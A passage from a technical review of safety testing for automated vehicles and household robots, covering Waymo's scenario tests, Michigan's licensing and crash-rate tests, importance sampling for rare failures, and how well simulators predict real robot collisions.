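*Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) describes how ISO/TS 15066 turns a limit on this energy into a speed limit. If the body part compresses like a spring of stiffness *k*, the peak force is *v*√(μ*k*). The specification assigns a hand a mass of 0.6 kg and a stiffness of 75 N/mm. An arm with an effective mass of 4 kg that hits a free hand at 0.5 m/s transfers 0.07 J and reaches about 99 N, well within the limit for a brief impact. If a wall keeps the hand from moving away, the energy is 0.5 J and the force is about 274 N, nearly twice the 140 N allowed for a trapped hand.

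None of these measures accounts for the danger of a knife or a pan of hot oil in the gripper, so cases with dangerous loads need their own groups.

### Waymo's Collision Avoidance Testing

Waymo's Collision Avoidance Testing covers situations where another road user does something surprising and the automated vehicle has to brake or swerve urgently. It does not cover broken sensors or conflicts that the automated vehicle starts. Waymo uses a simulated driver to help decide which cases to include.

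As Kusano and colleagues describe, the engineers combined types of road user, positions, manoeuvres and traffic controls, then removed combinations outside the operational design domain (ODD) or that could not lead to a conflict. They checked the rest against national crash databases to make sure they had covered every known type of crash. Crash reports contain little about the seconds before impact, so they also used naturalistic driving studies, in which cameras and sensors record ordinary people's driving, including crashes and near misses. These recordings and Waymo's own logs supplied realistic speeds and accelerations. Expert knowledge of the vehicle and the ODD also shaped the list, which includes factors such as hidden pedestrians, steep roads and low sun.

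When Waymo prepared to expand from the suburbs around Chandler, Arizona, to San Francisco and central Phoenix, it measured how the streets differed. Crowds of more than 20 pedestrians were 50 times as common in San Francisco, so the engineers added scenarios in which someone breaks away from a crowd into the vehicle's path. The final set had over 13,000 scenarios in 35 conflict groups, and 48% of them involved a pedestrian or cyclist. A company moving its robot from studio flats to family homes could make a similar comparison by counting, for example, how often someone sits on the floor.

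The simulated driver, called NIEON, is sober and always has its eyes on the conflict. No human driver is that attentive all the time. Its response time comes from human data and gets shorter when the surprise develops faster. Waymo sets a stricter response time for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for those with vehicles. The model tries braking alone, braking while swerving left, and braking while swerving right, and Waymo counts the best outcome, an advantage that real drivers don't have. In reconstructions of fatal crashes, the model prevented 84% of the serious injury risk for the driver who had to respond. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) calls for a careful and competent reference driver because a weak one would make the test too easy.

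For each group, Waymo counts collisions and serious injury events. A serious injury event is a collision in which the estimated probability of a serious injury reaches a threshold:

- 5% for a collision between vehicles
- 1.5% for a child pedestrian
- 10% for other pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists

The automated vehicle has to do at least as well as NIEON on both counts in each conflict group, in all vehicle conflicts combined, and in all pedestrian and cyclist conflicts combined. It doesn't have to match NIEON in every scenario.

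Cases that NIEON passes easily or can't possibly avoid add nothing to this comparison, according to Kusano and colleagues, because both drivers would have the same outcome. To check that a group contains enough cases in between, they vary NIEON's response time and test whether its collision rate changes by more than chance would explain. Suppose that NIEON collides in 20 of 100 scenarios and a slower version in 28. With the first rate as the baseline,

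*z* = (0.28 − 0.20) / √(0.20 × 0.80 / 100) = 2.0,

which just passes the usual threshold of 1.96. With 50 scenarios and the same rates, *z* would be only 1.4, and the engineers would add more scenarios to the group. The automated vehicle plays no part in this check, so its own weaknesses can't influence which scenarios the engineers add.

The vehicle met the criterion for both collisions and serious injury events. Kusano and colleagues don't give the number of collisions for either driver, so the margin is unknown. They also reviewed 419 simulated collisions based on road tests in which a safety driver had taken over. Although Waymo had been collecting scenarios for years, a quarter of these collisions (106) involved situations that its set did not cover, including 46 in which vehicles left parking spaces or driveways in unexpected ways. The engineers added scenarios for the missing situations.

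The comparison with NIEON also affected how Waymo judged an update. In one pedestrian group, the new software had more simulated collisions than the old because it braked early instead of passing close by. The update still met the criterion because NIEON's results changed too, since NIEON takes over from the position the vehicle's earlier behaviour has led to. This is reasonable if braking early is the safer habit. But a robot that often gets itself into difficult positions would also worsen its reference's results, so a robot tester should start the reference from a fixed position.

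The scenarios are not weighted by how often they happen, and Kusano and colleagues state that the aim is not to estimate an overall crash rate. A group of 500 scenarios may represent a rarer situation than a group of 50, so a 2% collision rate across all 13,000 could not be converted into crashes per million miles. Waymo uses the test alongside hazard analysis and simulated deployments based on recorded driving (*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*, Waymo, 2020).

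### The Driver Licensing Test

The University of Michigan's Driver Licensing Test grades each case by how hard the vehicle has to brake. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes the test, which is designed so that outsiders can test a vehicle without access to its software. Its 14 scenarios represent 71.5% of crashes in the urban domain studied.

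For the cut-in scenario, they extracted 11,701 cut-ins from recorded traffic. They then calculated how hard a car would have to brake at each possible combination of distance and relative speed, and compared this with how hard human drivers had braked.

| Risk level | Braking needed to avoid a collision | Included |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Gentler than in 80% of human cut-ins | No |
| Low | Harder than in 20–90% | Yes |
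| Mid | Harder than in 90–99% | Yes |
| High | Harder than in 99% | Yes, with the most cases per range of conditions |
| Infeasible | Harder than in any recorded cut-in | No |

This gave 46 cut-in cases. The vehicle attempts each case three times, and a single collision fails both the case and the whole scenario. Three runs are not many, since a vehicle that collides in 20% of runs will still pass all three 51% of the time.

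Liu and colleagues tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation. It passed six of the 14 scenarios and 499 of the 723 individual cases (69%), but its pass rate varied widely by scenario. It passed all 50 cases with a pedestrian on a crossing, 7 of 33 with a pedestrian crossing elsewhere, and none of the 51 in which an oncoming car drifted into its lane.

One failure was in a low-risk case. A pedestrian stepped out 14.7 m ahead of the vehicle. It braked late, at no more than 2.5 m/s², and hit the pedestrian. Poor vision can't explain this, because the researchers bypassed the perception software and gave the system the exact positions of everyone around it. An evaluator can't bypass perception this way with most VLAs.

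They also tried two of the scenarios on a test track with a Tesla Model 3, using a dummy car and a dummy child on low robotic platforms. The Tesla passed all ten cases. This shows that the method works with real vehicles, but ten cases are far too few to judge the car. A companion test, the Driving Intelligence Test, estimates a crash rate.

### A procedure for robots

Combining the two designs gives a procedure that a robot tester could follow:

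1. Sort the conflicts into groups by what happens and who could get hurt, such as "an adult reaches in front of a hot pan".
2. Take the ranges of speed and distance from recordings of people at home or at work, and use injury records to look for missing groups.
3. Calculate what each case demands of a reference agent with a fixed reaction time, and sort the cases into levels by how people cope with the same demand.
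4. Fix the list before running the policy, with cases at every level.
5. Run a better and a worse version of the reference, and add cases to any group that doesn't separate them.
6. Run each case several times and report every group and level separately.

The arm from the earlier example shows how the grading works. The reference is a person who reacts in 0.25 s, during which a gripper moving at 0.5 m/s travels 12.5 cm. The level boundaries are invented. In practice, they would come from recordings of people stopping with the same load. The last column is for the policy in the example, which always notices the hand but takes 0.1–0.6 s to react.

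| Distance to hand | Time to contact | Braking the reference needs | Level | Policy hits the hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cm | 1.0 s | 0.3 m/s² | Trivial | 0% |
| 30 cm | 0.6 s | 0.7 m/s² | Low | 20% |
| 20 cm | 0.4 s | 1.7 m/s² | Mid | 60% |
| 15 cm | 0.3 s | 5.0 m/s² | High | 80% |
| 12 cm | 0.24 s | No time to react | Infeasible | 92% |

The 30 cm case is strong evidence against this policy, which hits a hand one time in five when an attentive person would only have to slow down gently. By Waymo's reasoning, there would be little point in collecting more cases like it, because it is easy for the reference. Waymo relies on its other methods to find such failures, so a robot developer without those methods needs to include easy cases in the test.

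Evidence from driving also suggests that learned systems fail easy cases. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports tests of eight autopilots. All four that used AI failed in some cases that were not among the most critical, at rates of 1.7–7.3% in one or two types of scenario. Liu and colleagues cite research in which over 90% of automated vehicles' crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. However, finding failures in easy cases can take many runs. If a policy fails 1% of them, the evaluator needs about 300 independent runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

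Infeasible cases, where the robot can't avoid contact, are worth keeping in a separate group and scoring by speed or energy at contact, because a robot that can't avoid a person's hand can still hit it more gently. Some are infeasible only because the test starts too late, so an evaluator who wants to test foresight has to start the scenario a few seconds earlier.

Required braking is only one source of difficulty. A clear glass 50 cm away requires little braking but may be very hard for a robot to see. An evaluator could grade visibility without using the policy by showing people the robot's camera images and recording how quickly they find the glass. Cui and colleagues mix physical changes and reworded instructions in the levels of LIBERO-Safety. Labelling visibility, wording and required braking separately would show which causes the failures.

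The worse reference in step 5 should differ from the better one in more than reaction time. A group of cases may separate a fast reference from a slow one even if none of the cases include glass. Running a reference that can't detect transparent objects would reveal that omission.

### When one model's failures choose the cases

Building a hard test from scenes that an existing policy failed makes comparisons unfair, even though those scenes are clearly hard for at least one robot. Suppose policies A and B are tested on the same 1,000 scenes and each fails 100, including 20 that both fail. Both succeed 90% of the time. If the evaluator keeps only the scenes that A failed, A's success rate is 0% and B's is 80%. Keeping only the scenes that B failed would reverse the result.

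Chance adds another error. If A had the same 10% risk of failure in every scene, chance alone would determine which 100 scenes it failed, and it would pass about 90 of those on a second run. A developer who made an update between the two runs that had no effect might conclude that the update had fixed 90% of the failures.

Researchers have measured the first effect in language models. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) reports that filtering test questions against one model changed the ranking of the other models, and that models built on the same pretrained model as the filter never moved up. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (2026) calls scoring models on items chosen with those models' own outputs circular analysis.

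*AdvDiffuser* (2024) shows a similar pattern in driving. It compares several methods that generate dangerous traffic against a particular planner, the software that chooses a vehicle's path. The attacks tended to work best on planners structured like the targeted one, and a rule-based planner, which was built very differently, had the lowest collision rate. Robot models are often related too. For instance, OpenVLA-OFT is a further-trained version of OpenVLA, so a test built from OpenVLA's failures would probably be harder for OpenVLA-OFT than for π0.5.

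A search guided by failures can also select scenes that no robot could handle. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) addresses this by reporting failures on avoidable scenarios, with a simple reactive planner as the reference. It also compares each edited scenario with its unedited original to show how often the planners would have failed anyway. Two learned planners failed 5–15 percentage points more often on the edited scenarios than on the originals.

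Kusano and colleagues avoid adaptive sampling in their main test for another reason. If each software version gets different scenarios, engineers can't tell whether a change in the score comes from the software or the scenarios. Kusano and colleagues leave the search for unknown failures to other programmes and add what those programmes find to the fixed set.

A robot tester could likewise use failures to identify new groups of cases. If a policy hits a glass 23 cm away on a steel counter, the tester can define a group for glasses on reflective surfaces and draw cases, graded by the reference, from the whole range of distances. The original scene belongs on the developer's list of triggers to retest, not in a comparison between models.

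## Estimating rare failure rates from hard cases

In the graded hand example, the policy hit the hand in 20% of runs at 30 cm, 60% at 20 cm and 80% at 15 cm. To turn these figures into a collision rate, the tester has to know how often each case comes up. Suppose that in every million tasks, a hand lands 30 cm in front of the moving gripper 8 times, 20 cm in front 3 times and 15 cm in front once. These cases then produce

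8 × 0.2 + 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 4.2

collisions per million tasks. Importance sampling extends this calculation to scenarios that a tester draws at random.

### The estimator and its weights

Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that a task in actual use involves scenario *x*, and *f*(*x*) the probability that the policy collides in it. The collision rate per task is

μ = Σ *p*(*x*) *f*(*x*).

In plain testing, the tester draws scenarios as often as they occur in use, and the share of tests that end in a collision estimates μ. In importance sampling, the tester draws them from a different distribution *q*(*x*), which makes dangerous scenarios more common, and gives each test the weight

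*w*(*x*) = *p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*).

If a scenario is 1,000 times as common in the tests as in use, a collision in it counts as a thousandth of a collision. After *n* tests the estimate is

(1/*n*) Σ *w*(*x*ᵢ) *y*ᵢ,

where *y*ᵢ is 1 if test *i* ended in a collision and 0 if it didn't.

This estimate is unbiased, which means that its average over many repeats of the whole test campaign would equal the true rate. The expected contribution of one test is

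Σ *q*(*x*) × [*p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)] × *f*(*x*) = Σ *p*(*x*) *f*(*x*) = μ,

because *q* cancels. It cancels only if the tests have some chance of including every scenario in which the policy could collide. The tester also has to know *p*(*x*), since it appears in every weight.

A single campaign can still be far from the true rate. The variance of one test's contribution is

Σ *q*(*x*) *w*(*x*)² *f*(*x*) − μ² = μ(*w̄* − μ),

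where *w̄* is the average weight of the collisions that occur in actual use. To bring the standard error down to 10% of the rate, the tester needs

*n* = 100 × (*w̄*/μ − 1)

tests. In plain testing every weight is 1. A good choice of *q* gives nearly all collisions a tiny weight, so *n* falls. If the policy also collides in scenarios that *q* makes much rarer than they are in use, those collisions have huge weights, and *n* explodes.

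### Twenty million tests or 3,900

Suppose dangerous situations arise in 1 task in 10,000, and the robot collides in 5% of them and never otherwise. The true rate is then 5 collisions per million tasks.

| | Plain testing | Half the tests dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of a dangerous test | 1 | 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002 |
| Weight of an ordinary test | 1 | 0.9999 / 0.5 ≈ 2 |
| Tests needed for a 10% standard error | About 20 million | About 3,900 |
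| Collisions expected in those tests | 100 | 98 |

Both campaigns produce about 100 collisions, but the second needs only 1/5,000 as many tests. At two minutes per test, one robot would finish it in 130 hours, while plain testing would take 76 years.

The ordinary half of the tests adds nothing to this estimate, because none of those tests ends in a collision. If every test were dangerous, 1,900 would be enough, but the tester couldn't check the assumption that the robot never collides during ordinary tasks.

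### When the inputs are wrong

If dangerous situations actually arise in 1 task in 1,000, the true failure rate is 50 per million. The test results would be the same, so the tester would still report 5 per million with a standard error of 10%. That standard error covers only chance variation in the tests, not a mistake in the estimate of how often dangerous situations arise.

Measuring exposure can take longer than running the tests. To estimate how often the dangerous situations occur to within 10%, an observer needs to see about 100 of them, which means watching a million tasks. A hundred homes with 40 requests a day each would take at least 250 days to produce that many tasks. With a 10% error in each factor, the error in the collision rate would be about 14%.

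*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* describes the ISO 21448 approach, in which the developer multiplies the frequency of a triggering condition by the probability of hazardous behaviour when it occurs, and estimates each with its own confidence level. If each upper limit has a 2.5% chance of being too low, their product is an upper limit on the rate of hazardous behaviour from that condition with at least 95% confidence. But the system's behaviour can also affect which situations it encounters. A robot that waits until people have left the kitchen will encounter hands less often than the version it replaces, so the old frequency estimate may no longer apply.

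Keeping the two factors separate also lets evaluators adjust the collision rate for a different household without running new tests. If a household with a toddler produces dangerous situations ten times as often, its estimated collision rate is ten times as high, provided the dangerous situations are of the same kinds and in similar proportions.

The other mistake is harder to notice. Suppose the robot also collides in 1 ordinary task in 100,000. The true rate is then 15 per million, three times the earlier figure. In a campaign of 3,900 tests, the roughly 1,950 ordinary ones have a 2% chance of including such a collision. In the other 98% of campaigns, the tester will report about 5 per million and see nothing wrong.

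In the other 2% of campaigns, one ordinary collision adds 2/3,900, or 513 per million, to the estimate, which brings it to about 35 times the true rate. The estimate is still unbiased, because it averages 15 per million over all campaigns, but hardly any single campaign produces an estimate close to the true rate. The average weight *w̄* has risen from 0.0002 to 1.33, and a 10% standard error would now take 8.9 million tests, more than the 6.7 million that plain testing would need.

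Mixing in ordinary tests helps because, if they make up a share ε of all tests, no weight can exceed 1/ε. The tester then needs at most about 1/ε times as many tests as in plain testing, or twice as many if half the tests are ordinary. But the tester can't tell from this limit that something is missing. Ruling out ordinary collisions at a rate of 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 ordinary tests without a collision.

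### The Driving Intelligence Test

Liu and colleagues use importance sampling in the Driving Intelligence Test, which estimates a vehicle's crashes per mile. The vehicle drives laps of a simulated town with junctions and roundabouts, whereas in their Driver Licensing Test it attempts separate cases.

The first task is to model ordinary traffic, which supplies *p*. The simulated drivers use standard models for following other cars and changing lanes, and the car-following settings are fitted to recordings of real drivers. Drivers in these models don't crash, so Liu and colleagues added human error. At every time step, each driver has a small probability of overlooking another vehicle, a traffic light or a sign for a while.

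Liu and colleagues adjusted these probabilities to match five years of crash records from Michigan. The simulated drivers crash 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in the records. This comparison doesn't independently test the simulation, because it uses the same records as the adjustment. They also had no real data for checking the simulated traffic density, speeds and waiting times at lights.

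The second task is to make dangerous events frequent. At each time step, the software scores every manoeuvre open to the surrounding vehicles by

(probability that the driver does this) × (probability that it leads to a crash).

The testers treat the automated vehicle as a black box, so the software uses a model of a human driver in its place to estimate the second factor. The vehicle with the highest total becomes the challenger, and the rest drive normally. The software multiplies the probability of the predicted collision by 3,000 and caps the result at 0.1 for junctions and 0.01 elsewhere.

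For example, suppose a driver has a 1 in 100,000 chance of running a red light at a given moment, and the test raises that chance to 3%. If the driver runs the light and crashes, that step gives the crash a weight of 1/3,000. If the driver stops, the step has a weight of about 1.03. The weight of a lap is the product of the weights of all its steps, so 50 such moments in which the driver stops give a weight of about 4.6. The weights of long episodes can therefore be very uneven, which makes the estimate less precise.

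The test vehicle again ran Autoware.Universe. *TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes the traffic simulator and gives a second estimate for the same system.

| | Liu and colleagues | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Test episodes | About 3,500 | About 6,000 |
| Autoware crashes per million miles | 3,010 | 4,160 |
| Human crashes per million miles | 3.00 | 1.86 |
| Ratio | About 1,000 | About 2,200 |

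The two teams share members, and neither paper explains the differences. More than half of the gap between the ratios comes from the difference in human crash rates. A regulator who required a system to be "as safe as a human driver" would first have to settle on a human crash rate, and the rates in these papers differ by a factor of 1.6 even though both papers are about the same test facility.

Both estimates leave out part of the risk. As in the licensing test, the researchers bypassed perception, so Autoware could not crash by failing to detect someone. Liu and colleagues also excluded laps on which the vehicle got stuck, even though the test uncovered this fault. When another car edged into a small roundabout, Autoware sometimes replanned its path and then stopped permanently. Its developers fixed the fault after the researchers reported it.

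Importance sampling was hardly necessary for a system as unsafe as Autoware, which would crash about 100 times in 33,000 miles of plain simulation. The method is more useful for a system as safe as the average human driver, which would need 33 million miles to crash as many times.

### Scenario passes and crash rates

Autoware passed six of the 14 licensing scenarios, but that score can't be turned into a crash rate because it doesn't account for how often each scenario occurs on the road. (Liu and colleagues report eight passes in their introduction, but six in the abstract and results table.) Autoware failed the scenario in which an oncoming car drifts into its lane. It also failed the one in which a car merges into the roundabout Autoware is driving on, with failures in 55 of 74 cases. Each scenario counts as one failure, but a vehicle in a town full of roundabouts will meet merging cars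 far more often than drifting ones.

The roundabout weakness also showed up in the Driving Intelligence Test. Autoware didn't slow down for aggressive drivers when it had the right of way, which led to several crashes. This test weighted each crash by how often such drivers appear in the traffic model.

Continuous driving can also reveal failures that develop over several events. In one of Sun and colleagues' runs, a car cut in sharply and Autoware braked to a stop. The car drove off, but Autoware pulled away so slowly that the vehicle behind ran into it. Autoware would have passed a cut-in test that ended once the first car had left.

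### Training the traffic

The Driving Intelligence Test uses a fixed multiplier to make dangerous events more frequent. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) instead trained a neural network to decide when a surrounding vehicle should do something dangerous, and with what probability. They rewarded the network for lowering the variance of the crash-rate estimate. Almost every moment in traffic is uneventful, so they dropped the uneventful moments from the training data. On a simulated two-lane motorway, this removed 99.8% of the time steps.

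On that road, plain simulation needed 190 million episodes to estimate a vehicle's crash rate to within 30%, at 90% confidence. Simulation with the trained traffic needed 91,000 on average. Before weighting, crashes occurred in about 1 in 300 episodes with the trained traffic, compared with 1 in 6 million with the ordinary traffic model. Feng and colleagues also ran 234 million episodes of plain simulation, and the weighted results matched them on the overall crash rate, the types of crash and the impact speeds. A robot tester could make the same check on a simple task for which plain testing is feasible.

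Feng and colleagues then drove a real car running Autoware on two test tracks, with virtual traffic around it. The estimates reached the same precision after 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other, where plain testing would have taken more than 20 million runs on each. These savings depend on the traffic model. The researchers use "unbiased" to mean that the expected result equals that of their model of ordinary traffic. Track runs with virtual traffic will not show whether real drivers cut in twice as often as the simulated ones. The model also varies only the vehicles and the road layout, not conditions such as weather.

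In one version of the training, the network learned only from traffic that it was currently controlling. The finished test underestimated the vehicle's crash rate, even though crashes had become much more frequent during training, which looked like progress. Feng and colleagues found the error by comparing the estimate with the result of plain simulation. A tester who uses importance sampling because plain testing is impossible can't make this check.

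### Failures that the tests never reach

Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020) prove in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* that an underestimate of this kind can go undetected. They consider a normally distributed quantity *X* that causes a failure when it is too high (*X* ≥ γ) or too low (*X* ≤ −*k*γ). The tester knows only about the first kind of failure and centres the tests on γ.

In an invented robot version, *X* is the speed of a reaching hand, measured in standard deviations from the usual speed, with γ = 4 and *k* = 0.75. The robot hits hands that are at least 4 standard deviations faster than usual, because it can't stop in time. It also hits hands that are at least 3 standard deviations slower than usual, because it mistakes them for objects. It hits about 1.4 hands in every 1,000, nearly all of them slow.

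If the tester centres the tests on fast hands, a slow enough hand will turn up only about once in a trillion tests. The estimate then settles at about 3 in 100,000, which is 44 times too low. The measured error is small and shrinks as the tester adds tests, so the usual check for precision is falsely reassuring.

Arief and colleagues warn that popular automated methods have the same problem. These methods typically start from mild events and work towards rarer and worse ones, and they can miss a whole group of failures along the way. The remedy has three steps:

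1. Train a classifier on a first batch of tests to mark the region in which the system might fail, and widen that region until it can't leave out any failures.
2. Find the most likely way to fail in each part of the region.
3. Sample around all of these points, and estimate the probability of landing anywhere in the widened region.

The result is an upper limit on the failure rate. A poor classifier makes the limit too high, which is safer than making it too low. But the method is guaranteed to count every failure only if, roughly, making a condition more extreme never turns a failure into a success. The slow-hand example breaks this rule, and learned policies could easily break it too.

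*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator whose error guarantees hold for a finite number of samples. Such guarantees cannot cover a hazard that is missing from *p*. For example, if the model of the kitchen contains no glass, the estimated rate of breaking glass will be zero with very high confidence.

### Weighted tests of robot policies

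Robot researchers have begun to use these methods. In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) train a small network to predict which situations a policy will fail in. They use its scores to choose training data and test scenes, then weight the test results. They count task failures, which include some collisions but also harmless failures such as running out of time.

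The first example is a simulated four-legged robot, the Go2, crossing bumpy ground. The software can choose from 10,000 kinds of bump or hollow, which differ in position, width and height. The original policy had an estimated failure rate of 3.58 in 10,000, based on about 120,000 weighted runs. Those runs produced at least 681 failures, whereas the same number of plain test runs would have produced about 43.

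The second example is closer to household work. A real arm running π0.5 tried to put a banana on a plate in 50 weighted trials. The estimated failure rate was 11.15%, with a 95% interval of 6.22–16.72%. An interval of similar width would take about 140 plain trials, so the weighting seems to have reduced the number of trials needed. However, the weights were very uneven. He and colleagues report an effective sample size of 12.44, which means that for estimating a quantity unrelated to the weights, the 50 trials would be only about as informative as 12 plain ones. With so few trials, one more failure in a scene with a large weight could have changed the estimate considerably.

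Training and testing use the same risk predictor. This saves effort, but if the predictor wrongly rates a type of scene as safe, the policy gets less practice in it and the test rarely includes it, which could hide a weakness. Including a share of randomly chosen scenes reduces this danger. For the Go2, that share is only 1% when the predictor is in use, so a single step can have a weight of up to 100.

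The weights convert the results back to a pool of scenes that the researchers defined. He and colleagues acknowledge that such a pool may not match real deployment, and that their results do not certify safety around people. The estimate for the banana task therefore describes failures across their set of object positions, and would change if people usually left bananas near the edge of the table.

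*ROBOGATE* (2026) varies eight conditions in pick-and-place tasks, including friction, object weight (50 g to 2 kg) and the number of obstacles (none to five), to find where a policy starts to fail. Estimating a failure rate from these results would also require knowing how often a robot at a particular site meets each combination of conditions, such as a slippery 2 kg object with five obstacles around it.

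### A model of everyday life around a robot

For a robot, *p* has to describe what people ask for, which objects are present and where, and how people move. TeraSim offers a format for the last part. It describes each dangerous event by a trigger, a behaviour and a probability:

| | In traffic | In a kitchen (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A car comes within 20 m of one that is at least 5 m/s slower | A person stands within 1 m of the robot, facing the sink |
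| Behaviour | The driver fails to brake in time | The person steps back without looking |
| Probability | Adjusted until simulated crashes match crash records | Share of such moments in recordings from homes |

The probabilities also depend on each other. Suppose 5% of a robot's tasks involve a hot drink and a child is nearby during 2% of all tasks. If the two were independent, they would coincide in 1 task in 1,000. But if the family makes its hot drinks at breakfast, a child may be nearby for 20% of them, and the two would coincide in 1 task in 100. A tester who multiplied the separate frequencies would make the same tenfold error as in the worked example, even if both frequencies were exactly right.

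The time-use surveys and hospital records that could help set an injury limit would also give a rough check on how many injuries the simulated people should have. But they don't show how often one person reaches across another, so a tester would have to get that from recordings. Recordings of homes without a robot can't show how people behave around one, and people may keep their distance from a new machine and then stop paying attention to it after a month. Homes where human operators steer the robot at first, as 1X plans for NEO, could show how this behavior changes over time.

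The choice of stand-in also matters more for robots. In the Driving Intelligence Test, a model of a human driver predicts which manoeuvres are dangerous, which works well if the automated vehicle has trouble in the same situations as people. A model of a careful cook would rate a fast-moving hand as dangerous and a still wine glass as harmless. A policy that can't see glass would then do most of its damage in scenes that the tests treat as ordinary. Few tests cover those scenes, and each failure in them has a large weight in the estimate. Testers could also increase the frequency of scenes with triggers already known to make that policy fail, and keep a large share of ordinary tests to find unknown triggers.

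## Checking test results against real robots

Thousands of simulated episodes can give a very precise estimate of how often a robot collides in simulation. A real robot may collide far more or less often, and the difference can come from a setting that papers rarely mention.

### Sliding along walls

*Successful but Unsafe* (Pham, Luong and Le, 2026) examines one such setting with VLN-SAFE, a benchmark for robots that follow written directions through a building. The simulator, Habitat, has a map of the floor area where the robot's body fits. If a forward step would take the robot off this map, researchers commonly let it slide along the edge. Pham and colleagues compared this with blocking, in which the robot stays where it is, by running six published models on the same 1,839 routes with each setting. An episode was a success if the robot stopped within 3 m of its goal.

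| Model | Success with sliding | Success with blocking | Successes with contact (sliding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniNav | 67.5% | 31.4% | 56.8% |
| ETP-R1 | 64.6% | 50.5% | 41.7% |
| ETPNav | 56.9% | 41.5% | 40.2% |
| StreamVLN | 56.0% | 27.7% | 38.5% |
| CMA | 30.2% | 12.1% | 40.9% |
| Seq2Seq | 22.1% | 10.4% | 41.5% |

OmniNav ranks first under sliding and third under blocking. Contact explains much of the drop. Of the routes that a model completed with contact under sliding, 44–91% failed under blocking, compared with 11–42% of the routes it completed without contact.

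Blocking also lowered the share of successes that involved contact for five of the six models. Robots that hit something now tended to fail and no longer counted as successes, so the lower share doesn't mean the models drove more safely. The average share of steps that ended in contact rose from 4–8% to 14–62%.

The definition of contact matters just as much. Some software infers a collision when the robot fails to move, but a robot that slides along an obstacle keeps moving. With sliding, this check missed 78–88% of the episodes that contained contact. For ETP-R1, it would have detected contact in 6.4% of successful episodes instead of 41.7%.

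Pham and colleagues then added a guard that vetoes a forward step if the depth cameras show too little clearance or if the same step has already failed. With blocking, the guard removed 62–98% of the collision steps and raised success by 7–29 percentage points. With sliding, successful runs still had fewer collisions, but the success rate barely changed. A developer who tested only with sliding would conclude that avoiding walls does not improve task performance.

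Neither setting is right for every robot, because a real robot might scrape along the wall, push a chair aside or stall with its wheels turning. VLN-SAFE records no force or damage, includes no moving people and does not test the guard on a physical robot. Only three of the surveyed papers that report standard results on these tasks state which setting they used.

### Forces, soft objects and people

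Safety benchmarks need contact force from a simulator more than any other quantity, and it is hard to simulate accurately. In *Proprioceptive Finger Force Estimation for Reliable Box Manipulation* (2026), a robot finger made the same three taps on a real surface and in MuJoCo, a widely used physics simulator. The two force records differed by 5.3 N (root mean square). An error of that size hardly matters when testing against a 200 N limit, but it could make a simulator wrongly predict whether an egg would break.

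*LABIT* (2026), a benchmark for robotic assembly, explains where such differences come from. A part that sits a millimetre out of place touches a different surface first, which changes the direction and size of the force. The real gripper also holds the part at a slightly different angle, and the simulator uses nominal rather than measured values for stiffness, damping and friction. The simulation still reproduced the timing and rough size of the contacts.

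The simulator's numerical method can also affect the measured forces. *GS-Playground* (2026) simulates a gripper holding an object still, where the upward force should equal the object's weight. The force was off by an average of 1.7 N with one of MuJoCo's time-stepping methods and by less than 0.0001 N with another. *A Unified Complementarity-based Approach for Rigid-Body Manipulation and Motion Prediction* (2026) reports an impact simulated in MuJoCo in which a block repeatedly sank into the ground and gained energy without any physical source. Artefacts like these are a good reason to distrust force violations that last a single time step, which include most of those in SafeVLA-Bench's LIBERO tests.

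Simulating soft objects and liquids requires knowing properties that are hard to measure. *LLM4Robot-Bench* (2026), which pairs simulated tasks with real ones, uses measured sizes and masses but only an estimate of its jelly's elasticity. When its simulated robot wipes a whiteboard, the ink disappears according to a rule the researchers made up. That rule is adequate for scoring whether the board is clean, but a similar one would not show how far soup splashes.

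Human reactions are the least realistic part of the simulation. A simulator could replace the fixed hand paths in LIBERO-Safety with recordings of people flinching or grabbing a falling cup, but those people would have been reacting to a different movement from the one the simulated robot makes.

### Do simulated scores predict real ones?

Researchers usually check a simulator by running several policies both in it and on real robots, then correlating the success rates. These correlations range from very strong to too weak to be useful. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 with 752 real trials of picking up objects, and weaker evidence for opening and closing things.

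*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three simulated benchmarks with 1,115 real episodes. Five VLAs performed matching tasks in simulation and the real world while the researchers changed one aspect of the scene. The table shows how well each benchmark reproduced the real ranking of the models, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

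| What changed | VLA-Arena | SIMPLER | REALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Layout | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Wording | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Unfamiliar objects | 0.5 | Not tested | 0.7 |

These figures are rough, because a random ordering of five models would have a rank correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. The benchmarks also differed on which changes hurt the models' performance most. On real robots, unfamiliar objects hurt performance most, followed by changes in layout. VLA-Arena reversed that order, so a developer who relied on it might have fixed the wrong weakness first. REALM's order matched the real robots, and its average rank correlation rose from 0.70 to 0.88 after the researchers briefly trained the models on examples from it.

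*The Evaluation Bottleneck of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey of 582 papers, concludes that a simulator predicts real behaviour only for the robots, cameras and tasks for which someone has checked it. SIMPLER, for example, matched real results well on the two robot setups it was built around but did not predict the performance of newer general-purpose models.

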